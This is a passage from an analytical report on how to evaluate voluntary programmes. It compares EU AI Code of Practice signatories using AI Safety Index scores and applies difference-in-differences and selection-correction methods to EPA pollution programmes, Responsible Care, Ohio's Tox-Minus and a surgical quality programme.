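*MÖVE* scored signatories from public web pages, so a low score doesn't show that a signatory is ignoring the Code. The Transparency chapter asks signatories to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on the models, but it only encourages them to consider publishing the same information. A signatory could fill in the whole form, send it to the regulator when asked and still get a low score.

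### A difference-in-differences on published scores

Both of these comparisons cover a single point in time. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades leading developers on their safety practices, can be used to compare changes. *AI Safety Index* (2025) was published on 17 July 2025, a week after the Code and about two weeks before the Commission released the first list of signatories. The 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven companies appear in both editions. A score of 4 is an A, 3 a B, 2 a C, 1 a D and 0 an F.

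The calculation below illustrates the method with real numbers and is not an estimate of what the Code achieved.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
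| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

A simple comparison in 2026 would be very flattering to the Code. The three full signatories average 2.32 and the three non-signatories 0.89, a gap of 1.43, or well over a full letter grade. But the gap was already 1.48 in July 2025, before any of them had signed. Difference-in-differences removes this earlier gap, but the answer depends on where xAI goes:

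| Treatment of xAI | Signatories' average | Non-signatories' average | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a signatory | 1.93 to 1.90 (−0.03) | 0.68 to 0.89 (+0.21) | −0.03 − 0.21 = −0.24 |
| Counted as a non-signatory | 2.17 to 2.32 (+0.15) | 0.82 to 0.83 (+0.01) | 0.15 − 0.01 = +0.14 |
| Left out | 2.17 to 2.32 (+0.15) | 0.68 to 0.89 (+0.21) | 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06 |

Signing appears to have made companies worse when xAI is counted as a signatory, and better when it is counted as a non-signatory. All three results are smaller than one step on the grading scale, such as the 0.3 between a C and a C+. Leaving out Anthropic as well as xAI also reverses the result, from −0.06 to +0.01.

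xAI could reasonably be counted as either a signatory or a non-signatory. It signed the Safety and Security chapter, which is the closest of the three to the subject of a safety index. But it declined the other two, including the one on transparency, and the Index has a domain on information sharing. A careful evaluator would count xAI as a signatory for outcomes that the Safety and Security chapter covers and as a non-signatory for the rest, and would decide this before looking at the scores.

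xAI has so much influence because its score fell by 0.58, more than twice as much as any other score moved. The fall may have had little to do with the Code. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network, under a different law, after manipulated sexual images appeared there in connection with xAI's Grok. With only seven companies, one company's bad year can decide whether a programme seems to work.

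The calculation leaves out Alibaba and Mistral because the 2025 edition did not cover them. Alibaba, which did not sign, scored 0.87 in 2026, and Mistral, which signed, came last with 0.33. Including both in the 2026 averages would cut the gap between full signatories and non-signatories from 1.43 to 0.94. Without earlier scores, nobody can tell whether either company had improved.

### Why the result is not an estimate of the Code's effect

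Even a result that did not change sign would depend on the assumption of parallel trends. The Transparency Index offers a rough test of that assumption, since nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. The seven that later signed the whole Code fell by 2.4 points on average. Of the two that did not sign, Meta fell by 29 points and AI21 Labs by a smaller amount, so their average fell by at least 14.5 points. A difference-in-differences estimate would therefore show the signatories improving by at least 12 points relative to the non-signatories, and almost none of that can have come from a Code published in July 2025. Trends also varied widely among the signatories: IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37. This test uses a different index, and 55 of its 100 indicators were new in 2025, but it gives little reason to expect parallel trends in the following year.

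The AI Safety Index also changed between editions. The 2026 panel had seven reviewers, not all of whom had served in 2025, and they graded companies on a different mix of indicators. These changes affect the comparison only if they favoured either signatories or the companies that declined. For example, a panel that values published research more highly would raise Anthropic's score relative to DeepSeek's even if neither company had changed. Reviewers also choose their own weights, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores using only the grades from reviewers who served on both panels.

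The scores in the two editions seem hard to compare. Six of the seven companies scored higher in 2026 than in 2025, yet a main finding of the 2026 edition is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Axios reported this in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies may have improved enough in other ways to outweigh the retreat, or the newer panel may have graded more generously. The overall scores are not enough to tell which. Three of the four companies had signed the Code, so signing evidently did not prevent this kind of retreat.

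More fundamentally, joining can raise a company's Index score without making its models safer. Ten of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition concern information sharing and four concern safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter will have to maintain a framework, and publishing it can earn credit, so the Index is not a common measure of outcomes for signatories and companies that declined. The panel also uses a survey where companies can describe non-public practices, which gives a company that likes to cooperate with outsiders another way to score well.

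Official enforcement records would not solve this. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office has said that it may send more requests to non-signatories because it knows less about how they comply. If it then finds more violations among non-signatories, part of the difference will be due to the additional scrutiny. By November 2026 the Commission was also questioning two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

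The 2026 scores use evidence from before enforcement began, so any effect they measure would be that of signing when nobody could yet be fined. The Commission had also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the Code merely because they did not implement all of it at once. The assumption of no anticipation may fail too, because many interested parties took part in the drafting and some companies may have adjusted their practices before July 2025.

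### Non-signatories that the law and other programmes also affected

Non-signatories cannot show what would have happened without the Code, because the EU AI Act also pressed them to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta refused to sign the Code but still had to comply with the Act, and its score rose by 0.26, slightly more than any signatory's.

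The Code can also influence non-signatories directly. The Commission suggests that they explain their compliance through a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. A non-signatory that does this has to study the Code item by item, and will probably adopt some of it because copying a measure is easier than defending a different one. The more useful the Code is as a guide to the law, the more this spillover will improve non-signatories and reduce the difference between them and signatories.

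In *MÖVE*, the model with the best documentation was Apertus 70B from Swiss AI, which scored 38 points out of 42. Its developers designed it to comply with the AI Act, but Swiss AI is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Its score therefore raises the average for non-signatories and makes the Code look less effective, although good documentation is what the legislators wanted. The Act also requires every developer to publish a summary of what it trained its models on, whether or not it has signed the Code. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise transparency scores from 2026, but a comparison of signatories with non-signatories may miss most of the improvement.

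Closer supervision could even make non-signatories improve faster than signatories. If Meta expects more questions from the regulator because it did not sign, it has an extra reason to put its documents in order. The estimated effect of signing could then be negative, even if signing had helped every company that signed.

All three non-signatories in the calculation had joined at least one other voluntary programme, which further complicates the comparison. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledge, and DeepSeek had joined other Chinese companies in signing domestic safety commitments in December 2024. Chinese companies must also follow their government's rules, and the Future of Life Institute thinks the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect this regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If those rules or commitments led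 Z.ai to improve, the calculation subtracts that improvement from the Code's estimated effect.

With xAI excluded, signatories gained 0.15 and non-signatories 0.21, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −0.06. Suppose that none of the six companies would have improved on its own, and that the Code caused the signatories' gain while the AI Act and Chinese programmes caused the non-signatories' gain. The Code then raised its signatories' scores by 0.15, and the estimate is wrong by 0.21. But the same scores would appear if all six companies would have gained 0.21 anyway and signing had reduced the signatories' gain by 0.06.

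An evaluator could try to avoid the Chinese programmes by using Meta as the only non-signatory. Like the three full signatories, Meta is an American developer that signed the White House and Seoul pledges and has to comply with the AI Act. The result is 0.15 − 0.26 = −0.11. This comparison is fairer in one respect, but the estimate of what would have happened without signing now comes from a single company, so anything else that changed at Meta between July 2025 and June 2026 would look like an effect of the Code.

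## Chemical pollution: two voluntary programmes judged on the same public register

The comparisons for the EU Code relied on a handful of developers and on scores that signing could raise by itself. Researchers who study voluntary pollution programmes in the United States can compare hundreds of firms and have a better outcome measure, the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories report to this public register, run by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

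Plants have the same duty to report to the register whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, and the register has figures for both groups from before the programmes began. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, chose it because firms that disclose voluntarily tend to do so when it suits them. Griffiths and colleagues mention a voluntary greenhouse-gas registry whose participants increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs.

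The register is less reliable because plants supply their own figures, some of which are estimates. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, dropped two metal-finishing plants whose emissions had changed so sharply that they suspected a paperwork error or a new method of estimation. Such errors mostly add noise, but they would bias a comparison if plants under a pledge were quicker to adopt methods that gave lower figures. The register also tracks production poorly, so it is hard to tell whether a plant has become cleaner or is producing less. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

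### The 33/50 programme and its 1988 baseline

The EPA's first voluntary programme for polluters began in 1991. It asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, which accounted for over three-quarters of the total. It invited 4,534 others in July 1991 and more in later years. Of the 10,167 companies invited, 1,294 joined, or about one in eight. Each had to file a plan, but the EPA could not penalise a company for missing its target or dropping out.

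The EPA considered the programme a success. Between 1990 and 1996, participants' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3%. However, non-participants' releases also fell, by 42.9%. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. Excluding them lowers the combined reduction for participants and non-participants from 52% to about 45%.

The EPA measured both targets from 1988, three years before the programme began. Bi and Khanna point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that a firm could therefore join in 1991 and get credit for cuts it had already made. In Innes and Sam's sample, participants reduced their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, which took them more than halfway to the first target. Non-participants reduced theirs by 35.5%, so on average they had met the first target before the programme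 began.

Earlier cuts inflated the official record, but it is less clear that they led firms to join. Innes and Sam found that firms with smaller earlier cuts were somewhat more likely to join than otherwise similar firms, perhaps because they had more to gain from the EPA's technical help. Vidovic and Khanna found no clear relationship in their main sample of plants, but in a larger sample, plants that had already cut more were more likely to join.

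Regulatory trouble is a better predictor of joining. The average participant in Innes and Sam's sample had 13.5 air-pollution inspections in 1989 and 1990, compared with 2.6 for the average non-participant. Participants were also much larger, but even after allowing for size and other traits, a recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced inspections by about a quarter and enforcement actions by 44%, although the EPA had said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement.

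If researchers had counted recorded violations, participants would have looked better partly because inspectors visited them less often. The register avoids this detection effect because plants must report their releases even if no inspector comes.

### Predicting who joins, then estimating the effect

Participants and non-participants differed so much that researchers had to model the decision to join. Brouhle and colleagues set out one common procedure clearly, in a study of a later EPA programme for metal-finishing plants. The evaluator begins by estimating how recorded traits, such as size, location and past inspections, affect a plant's chance of joining:

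chance of joining = Φ(b₁ × recorded traits)

Here b₁ is a set of weights that the evaluator estimates from the data, and Φ converts the resulting score into a probability between 0 and 1. The evaluator uses this formula to calculate a predicted chance for every plant, including those that stayed out. The next equation concerns the outcome:

change in releases = a × joining + b₂ × changes in other recorded traits + unrecorded influences

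The number a is the effect of the programme. An ordinary regression will give a biased estimate of a if joining is related to the unrecorded influences, for instance because managers who had already ordered cleaner equipment were more likely to sign up. The evaluator therefore replaces the actual decision with the predicted chance of joining. This prediction depends only on recorded traits, so a manager's private plans cannot affect it directly.

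For this to work, a variable that predicts joining must be left out of the outcome equation. This variable, called an instrument, must change the chance of joining and be related to the outcome only through joining. Vidovic and Khanna used three instruments, including whether the EPA had invited the plant's parent company in the first wave.

An invented example shows how an instrument works. Suppose 60% of plants invited early join, compared with 20% of those invited late. Releases fall by an average of 26 tonnes per plant in the early group and 22 in the late group. If the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 40 percentage points of joining must have caused the extra 4-tonne fall. Joining therefore cut releases by an average of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 tonnes at the plants that joined because their invitation came early. The evaluator does not need to know anything else about why plants joined.

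The calculation fails if the early letter alarmed managers into cutting pollution whether or not they joined, or if the early group would have cut more anyway. The second is a concern for 33/50 because the EPA wrote first to the largest polluters. Another of Vidovic and Khanna's instruments, a plant's cuts between 1988 and 1990, is open to a similar objection, because a plant that has already made the easy cuts may find later ones harder whether or not it joins. Statistical tests can show that several instruments give conflicting results, but they can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

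Innes and Sam use the predicted chance differently. They keep the actual decision in the outcome equation and add a term, the inverse Mills ratio, that measures how surprising the decision was. The term is about 1.75 for a firm that joined despite a predicted chance of 10%, about 0.2 for a firm that joined with a predicted chance of 90%, and negative for non-participants. An unlikely participant probably had some reason for joining that is missing from the data, and the added term allows for a link between such reasons and pollution. This relies on the unrecorded influences following a bell-shaped distribution.

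In Innes and Sam's results, the term has a positive coefficient, meaning that the hidden traits that led firms to join were also associated with higher releases, a pattern called adverse selection.

### Why the estimates for 33/50 disagree

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the US chemical industry and found that firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future liabilities and compliance costs. After correcting for selection, they concluded that the programme had reduced releases significantly. Innes and Sam put the estimated reduction at just under 19%.

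Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, studied individual plants and also modelled the decision to join. She found that plants with more inspections or penalties were more likely to participate, and that in most industries the programme did not reduce participants' releases. But she had no data on which plants had made commitments, so she counted every plant of a participating company as a participant. Figures that Vidovic and Khanna obtained later suggest that only about one in six of these plants had made its own commitment. If the others did little, including them would have made any effect look smaller.

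In a 2007 firm-level study, Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect Khanna and Damon had reported disappeared once they accounted for general year-to-year changes. Firms could join only from 1991, when releases were already falling almost everywhere, so a model that omits this trend may attribute part of the general decline to the programme. According to Griffiths and colleagues, Vidovic and Khanna thought the main reason for the lack of effect was that participants could count earlier reductions towards their goals.

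Innes and Sam also allowed for yearly changes but came to the opposite conclusion. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that joining cut participants' releases by over 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of this reduction came in 1992, the first full year of the programme. Participants may have made the easy improvements at once, or firms may have joined because they had already planned large cuts for 1992. The correction for selection may not fully remove the effect of such plans.

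Innes and Sam's choice of units may also explain part of the 45%. They measured releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and in 1990 the average participant released 0.90 million pounds and the average non-participant 0.12 million. Suppose every firm would have cut its releases by 40% without the programme, which is 0.36 million pounds for the average participant and 0.05 million for the average non-participant. An equation that assumes the same yearly change in pounds for every firm could then attribute the other 0.31 million, over a third of participants' releases, to the programme even if it had no effect. Innes and Sam's equation has controls, such as the number of employees, that may remove some of this bias. Still, the gap in their data is much smaller in percentages, at about 16 points. From 1991 to 1995, releases fell by 50% at the average participant and 34% at the average non-participant.

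Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 paper estimates only what a plant's own pledge added to its parent company's. All 2,034 plants in the main sample belonged to companies that had joined, but only 126 had made their own commitment to the EPA. The researchers modelled the company's decision, then the plant's, and then the plant's releases, and concluded that participation was not associated with a decline in them. Because the parents of the other 1,908 plants had also promised to cut pollution, the comparison leaves out anything a company's pledge achieved at all of its plants.

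The paper is also weaker evidence of no effect than its conclusion suggests. The first of its three main estimates, converted into a percentage, is a 43% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from a 75% reduction to a 29% increase. The third, which also takes account of inspections, is a statistically significant 57% reduction. An analysis of the larger sample of 8,583 plants, regardless of whether the parent company had joined, again showed no significant effect. Bi and Khanna had found a significant reduction among plants that joined, but when Vidovic and Khanna applied that method to their own data, participants' emissions appeared to rise.

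A programme could also reduce pollution at some plants and increase it at others. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, argue that joining brings lighter regulation and a better reputation, but also closer public scrutiny, which puts the most pressure on heavy polluters. In a sample of plants that joined in 1991 and plants that never did, they estimate that joining reduced emissions by 55% at plants above a certain level of pollution and more than doubled them at plants below it. The average effect was a reduction of about 25%. If so, studies with different mixes of large and small polluters would get different results. The evidence for harm at the cleaner plants is fragile, though, because the increase did not appear when the researchers included plants that joined later.

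Zhang and Khanna also cite research that found a larger effect after allowing for the spread of cleaner technology to non-participants. A modest reduction seems more likely than none or the 45% that Innes and Sam estimate, but the studies do not settle the question. Using a common outcome measure removed one source of dispute, but researchers still disagreed about who counted as a participant, which trend to subtract and why firms had joined.

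### Responsible Care: members that did no better, and perhaps worse

The chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association made participation a condition of membership. Members adopted codes of conduct, one of which called for continuing reductions in pollution. Until 2002 they assessed their own progress each year. No outsider had to certify the results, and members faced no penalty for failing to carry out the codes.

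Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise an influential test of the programme that King and Lenox published in 2000. King and Lenox found that members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members when they did not correct for selection. When they compared each plant only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think this result is hard to interpret, because it depended on the few plants whose membership changed and on the register's unreliable production figures.

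Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data cover 2,735 chemical plants, belonging to 1,523 firms, from 1988 to 2001. Their main outcome is air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity. Employee numbers are an imperfect proxy for output, but the results were similar when they used total pollution.

Their instruments rely on companies joining on behalf of all their plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, so Dow is more likely to join and bring in its Louisiana plant, although nothing about that plant has changed. Conditions in New Jersey can therefore serve as an instrument for the Louisiana plant's membership. This works only if cleaner technology does not spread from one plant to the other.

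About a quarter of the plants in the sample are their owner's only plant, so the researchers also needed instruments that work for single plants. One was whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This is fairly convincing, since no firm can have joined then for the sake of the programme, though long-standing members may differ from other firms in other ways. Another was whether the firm was a member the year before. That seems weaker, because whatever hidden trait led a firm to join last year may still affect its pollution this year.

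Before the correction for selection, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee, after allowing for factors such as plant size, industry and earlier pollution. With the instruments, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. Selection therefore accounted for at least 15 of the 20 percentage points. The firms that joined seem to have been those that found it harder to reduce pollution, another case of adverse selection.

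The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate runs from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase, so a large benefit is very unlikely. In some versions of the analysis, members did significantly worse, by 7% to 9%. That is more than a year of normal progress, since the average plant's pollution intensity was falling by about 6% a year. These figures come from a working paper. Zhang and Khanna summarise the 2013 journal version as finding that participants increased their emissions compared with non-participants.

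Because Responsible Care had no penalties, members may have relied on the good reputation that came with joining instead of cutting pollution. King and Lenox suggested another explanation, that the public was putting more pressure on companies that had not joined. As with the EU Code, members could then fall behind only because non-members had improved.

In 2002 Responsible Care introduced certification by outside auditors. According to Zhang and Khanna, a 2019 study by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found that the programme was still ineffective and that certification may have increased members' emissions. This is evidence against the idea that the programme had failed only because nobody checked on members.

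An auditor can establish whether a member has the procedures it claims, but not whether it would have had them without joining. Certification may also deter or drive out careless firms, which would make the membership look better even if no firm had changed. The programme tightened its goals around the same time, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the audits from those of the new goals by comparing members before and after 2002.

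### Tox-Minus: comparing by invitation

Firms' reasons for joining complicate studies of 33/50 and Responsible Care, but they matter much less in a comparison made possible by a smaller programme in Ohio. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and gave them a month to reply. Participants set their own five-year goals for reducing toxic releases and received publicity and technical help in return. Forty-four of the invited plants joined, as did nine without a formal invitation.

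Griffiths and colleagues had enough data for 48 participants and 264 non-participants. Their average air emissions, in pounds, changed as follows:

| | 2003 | 2012 | Change in pounds | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,006,044 | 311,980 | −694,064 | −69% |
| All non-participants | 272,164 | 100,440 | −171,724 | −63% |
| 48 matched non-participants | 801,059 | 351,697 | −449,362 | −56% |

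Difference-in-differences gives participants an extra reduction of about 522,000 pounds compared with all non-participants, and about 245,000 compared with the matched plants. In percentages, the extra reduction is 6 points compared with all non-participants and 13 compared with the matched plants, so matching more than halves the apparent benefit in pounds but doubles it in percentage points. The table also leaves out plants that did not report in 2012. These included only three participants, but 78 of the non-participants for which the researchers had collected data, most of which had gone out of business. Counting closed plants as having zero emissions would have made non-participants look better for reasons unrelated to pollution control.

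These comparisons still depend on who chose to join. An alternative is to compare all the invited plants, including those that refused, with the uninvited ones. The agency decided which plants to invite, so managers who cared about the environment or already planned to install cleaner equipment could not select themselves into the invited group. This comparison estimates the effect of offering the programme, which is often what a government needs to know, because it cannot make anyone accept a voluntary offer.

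The Ohio data also allow the effect of the letter to be separated from that of joining. In the matched sample, Griffiths and colleagues estimated how emissions changed after the programme began for each combination of invitation and participation. Adding up their coefficients gives these differences from plants that were neither invited nor joined, in pounds a year:

| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
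| Joined | −889,893 | −579,489 |
| Did not join | −708,172 | 0 |

Invited plants that refused to join had an estimated extra reduction about four-fifths as large as that of invited plants that accepted. Joining added only about 182,000 pounds to the reduction among invited plants. The figure for uninvited plants that joined is much larger, but the data include only seven such plants.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that refusers may have taken the letter as a warning. They learned from it that the state considered them among its worst polluters, and they may have cut emissions to avoid further attention. If so, comparing participants with invited refusers would miss most of the programme's effect. An invitation would also be a poor instrument for joining, because it would change emissions even among those that didn't join. This is a reason to distrust the use of early invitations as an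 instrument in the 33/50 research, although Ohio's letters belonged to a different programme and came 16 years later.

However, the evidence that the letters worked is weak. Invited plants that refused to join did no better than uninvited ones when the researchers used logarithms, which compare proportional changes. Griffiths and colleagues propose that refusers focused on cutting total pounds because they had not set percentage goals. A simpler explanation is that the agency had invited the largest polluters, which would cut the most pounds even if every plant cut by the same percentage. There is better evidence that joining reduced the pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act. Participants cut these pollutants more in both pounds and percentages, though the percentage result is marginally significant.

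Comparing invited plants with uninvited ones therefore replaces selection by the plants with selection by the agency. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2012) compares plants in states that had voluntary pollution-prevention programmes with plants in states that did not. Griffiths and colleagues report the result as a reduction of 10% to 15% in the average plant's annual releases. The average includes plants that never joined, so it can capture benefits that spread to them. But this comparison has a similar selection problem, because states that set up such programmes may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution.

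To deal with the agency's selection, Griffiths and colleagues considered comparing plants just above and just below its cut-off. The 100th and 101st largest polluters should be much alike, except that only one gets a letter. The researchers rejected this design because they could not reproduce the agency's list from the emissions data, which suggests that it had also used other criteria, and because too few plants were near the cut-off. Even among plants with between half and twice the emissions of the 100th, only 21 had been invited, and 10 of those had joined. If Ohio had drawn 100 names at random from its 200 largest polluters, the invited and uninvited plants would have differed only by chance.

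## Hospitals that joined a surgical quality programme

The American College of Surgeons runs the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, which hospitals can join voluntarily to find out how safe their surgery is. It grew out of a programme for military veterans' hospitals in the 1990s and began enrolling more private hospitals in 2004. Hospitals that join sign an agreement and pay an annual fee, according to the College. By 2013, 492 hospitals were contributing data.

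*Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment in the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* (Montroy, Breau and colleagues, 2016) describes how the programme works. Trained reviewers at each hospital record up to 135 facts about each patient, including earlier illnesses and any complication or death within 30 days of the operation. All reviewers follow the same process, and auditors check their work. Large hospitals usually enter only a sample, the first 40 eligible operations in every eight-day period. Twice a year, each hospital receives a report comparing its deaths and complications with the number expected for patients as ill as its own. The public does not see these reports, and each hospital decides how to respond to bad results.

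Like AI developers that work with UK AISI or CAISI, participating hospitals get an expert assessment of their weaknesses and then choose how to respond. But hospital staff collect the data themselves, whereas the government institutes run their own tests. The surgical programme also counts harm that has already happened to patients, rather than looking for dangers before release as AI testers do. Surgeons repeat the same operations thousands of times a year, so evaluators can detect small changes in risk, while AI developers release only a few major models a year.

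### Most participants improved

The early case for the programme came from participants' own records. *Does Surgical Quality Improve in the American College of Surgeons* (Hall, Hamilton and colleagues, 2009) covered 118 hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and found that 66% had improved on deaths and 82% on complications. The researchers divided each hospital's deaths or complications by the number expected given its patients' condition, so a hospital with 12 deaths where 10 were expected would score 1.2. On average, this ratio fell by 0.174 for deaths and 0.114 for complications. Hall and colleagues estimated that 183 participating hospitals avoided about 9,600 complications in 2007. The true number was possibly five to ten times as high, because the reviewers only sampled operations.

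If only luck had changed, about half of the hospitals would have improved, so improvement at 66% and 82% of them is good evidence that surgery there became safer. The programme may be the reason, but most hospitals would also have improved if surgery was becoming safer everywhere.

Participants also do better than other hospitals in a simple comparison. HealthExec's *Surgical patients at ACS NSQIP hospitals show lower mortality rates* describes an analysis of almost 1.2 million patients in which they had significantly lower death rates. The College notes that nine of the ten hospitals that a news magazine ranked best in America take part. These hospitals were presumably excellent before they joined, so this looks more like selection than an effect of the programme.

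### Non-participants improved as well

In February 2015 the medical journal *JAMA* published two studies that compared changes at participating hospitals with changes at other hospitals. The Hospitalist's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements* summarises both.

Nicholas Osborne and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared 263 participating hospitals with 526 similar hospitals that had not joined. They used billing records from 2003 to 2012 from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that covers most older Americans. The records were for 1,226,479 patients aged 65 to 99 who had one of 11 riskier operations, such as removing part of the colon or repairing a weakened aorta. Medicare keeps these records whether or not a hospital has joined, so they provide the same measure of outcomes for both groups, as the emissions register did for factories.

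*Association of Hospital Participation in a Surgical Outcomes Monitoring Program* (Etzioni, Wasif and colleagues, 2015) covers 345,357 planned hospital stays at 113 hospitals between January 2009 and July 2013, taken from a database that academic hospitals share. The 39% of hospitals that took part in the programme treated half of the patients.

In the table, a figure of 1 means participants and non-participants changed by the same proportion, and a figure below 1 means participants improved more. Osborne's team reported relative risks. Etzioni's team reported odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when an outcome is rare.

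| Study | Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne and colleagues, three years after joining | Death within 30 days | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| | Serious complication | 0.96 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| | Second operation | 0.97 | 0.77 to 1.16 |
| | Readmission within 30 days | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.03 |
| Etzioni and colleagues | Any complication | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| | Serious complication | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.03 |
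| | Death in hospital | 1.04 | 0.94 to 1.14 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Osborne's team also found no saving for Medicare. Its payments per patient at participating hospitals rose by an estimated $40 relative to non-participants, with a confidence interval from a $268 decrease to a $348 increase.

According to The Hospitalist, the unadjusted 30-day death rate fell from 4.6% to 4.2% at participating hospitals over the study period, and from 4.9% to 4.6% at non-participating hospitals. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.4 − (−0.3) = −0.1 percentage points, or 1 life saved in every 1,000 operations. Without data from non-participating hospitals, which the earlier evidence lacked, an evaluator might credit the programme with saving 4 lives in every 1,000.

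Hall and colleagues were therefore probably right that participants had improved, but this was weak evidence that the programme worked, because hospitals outside it were improving at almost the same rate. *Why We Should Not Be Indifferent to Specification Choices for Difference-in-Differences* (Ryan, Burgess and Dimick, 2015) gives another example from surgery. In 2006 Medicare restricted payment for weight-loss operations to hospitals certified as centres of excellence. Complications then fell among Medicare patients, and early studies attributed this to the policy. Later work found a similar fall among patients with commercial insurance, whom the policy did not cover.

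The *JAMA* results do not rule out a modest benefit. For a hospital where 4.5% of patients die, the interval of 0.89 to 1.03 means between about 5 fewer deaths and 1 more per 1,000 operations. The central estimate is roughly 2 fewer deaths per 1,000, a benefit a hospital might gladly pay for.

The two studies also answer slightly different questions. Osborne's team compared each hospital before and after it joined. Etzioni's team dropped a hospital's data from the day it joined or left, so the study mostly compares long-standing participants with hospitals that stayed out. If a hospital joined in 2006 and made all its improvements by 2008, it would start the study in 2009 with a low complication rate and might not improve further. Difference-in-differences would treat that low rate as a fixed difference between hospitals and subtract it. In *Surgical Metrics Do Not Provide a Clear Path to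 Improvement*, Etzioni told the Mayo Clinic that his team was asking only whether participants' results improved differently over time, not which hospitals had better results.

### Building a matched comparison

Osborne's study used matched difference-in-differences. To choose comparison hospitals, his team estimated each hospital's propensity score and matched every participant with two non-participants. Using two matches instead of one reduces the influence of chance, though the second is usually less similar to the participant than the first. According to Infection Control Today's *Study finds issuing hospital report cards had no impact surgical outcomes*, participants were larger than the comparison hospitals, did more operations and were more often teaching hospitals. The researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses and for hospital traits such as size, region and teaching status.

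Ryan and colleagues tested whether matching helps by taking real quality scores for 3,192 hospitals from 2004 to 2009 and pretending that some hospitals had started a programme in 2007. (Ryan and Dimick also worked on the Osborne study.) Because they had made up the programme, they knew its true effect and could check which methods recovered it. They repeated this 200 times for each of three ways of assigning hospitals to the programme. When assignment was random, matching made little difference. When hospitals with better scores, or faster-improving scores, were more likely to participate, matching on the scores from each earlier year gave much more accurate estimates. The test favoured matching because participation depended only on past scores that the researchers could see, whereas real hospitals may also join for reasons nobody recorded.

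Hospitals join in different years and non-participants have no joining date, so the evaluator can then give each non-participant the joining date of the participant it is matched with. Osborne's team compared participants and non-participants over the same period, from three years before each participant joined to at least two years afterwards.

The evaluator then plots both groups' results for the years before joining. The lines need not be at the same height, but they should run roughly parallel. Suppose the complication rates are as follows (the figures are invented):

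| | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12.0% | 11.5% | 11.0% |
| Non-participants | 13.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

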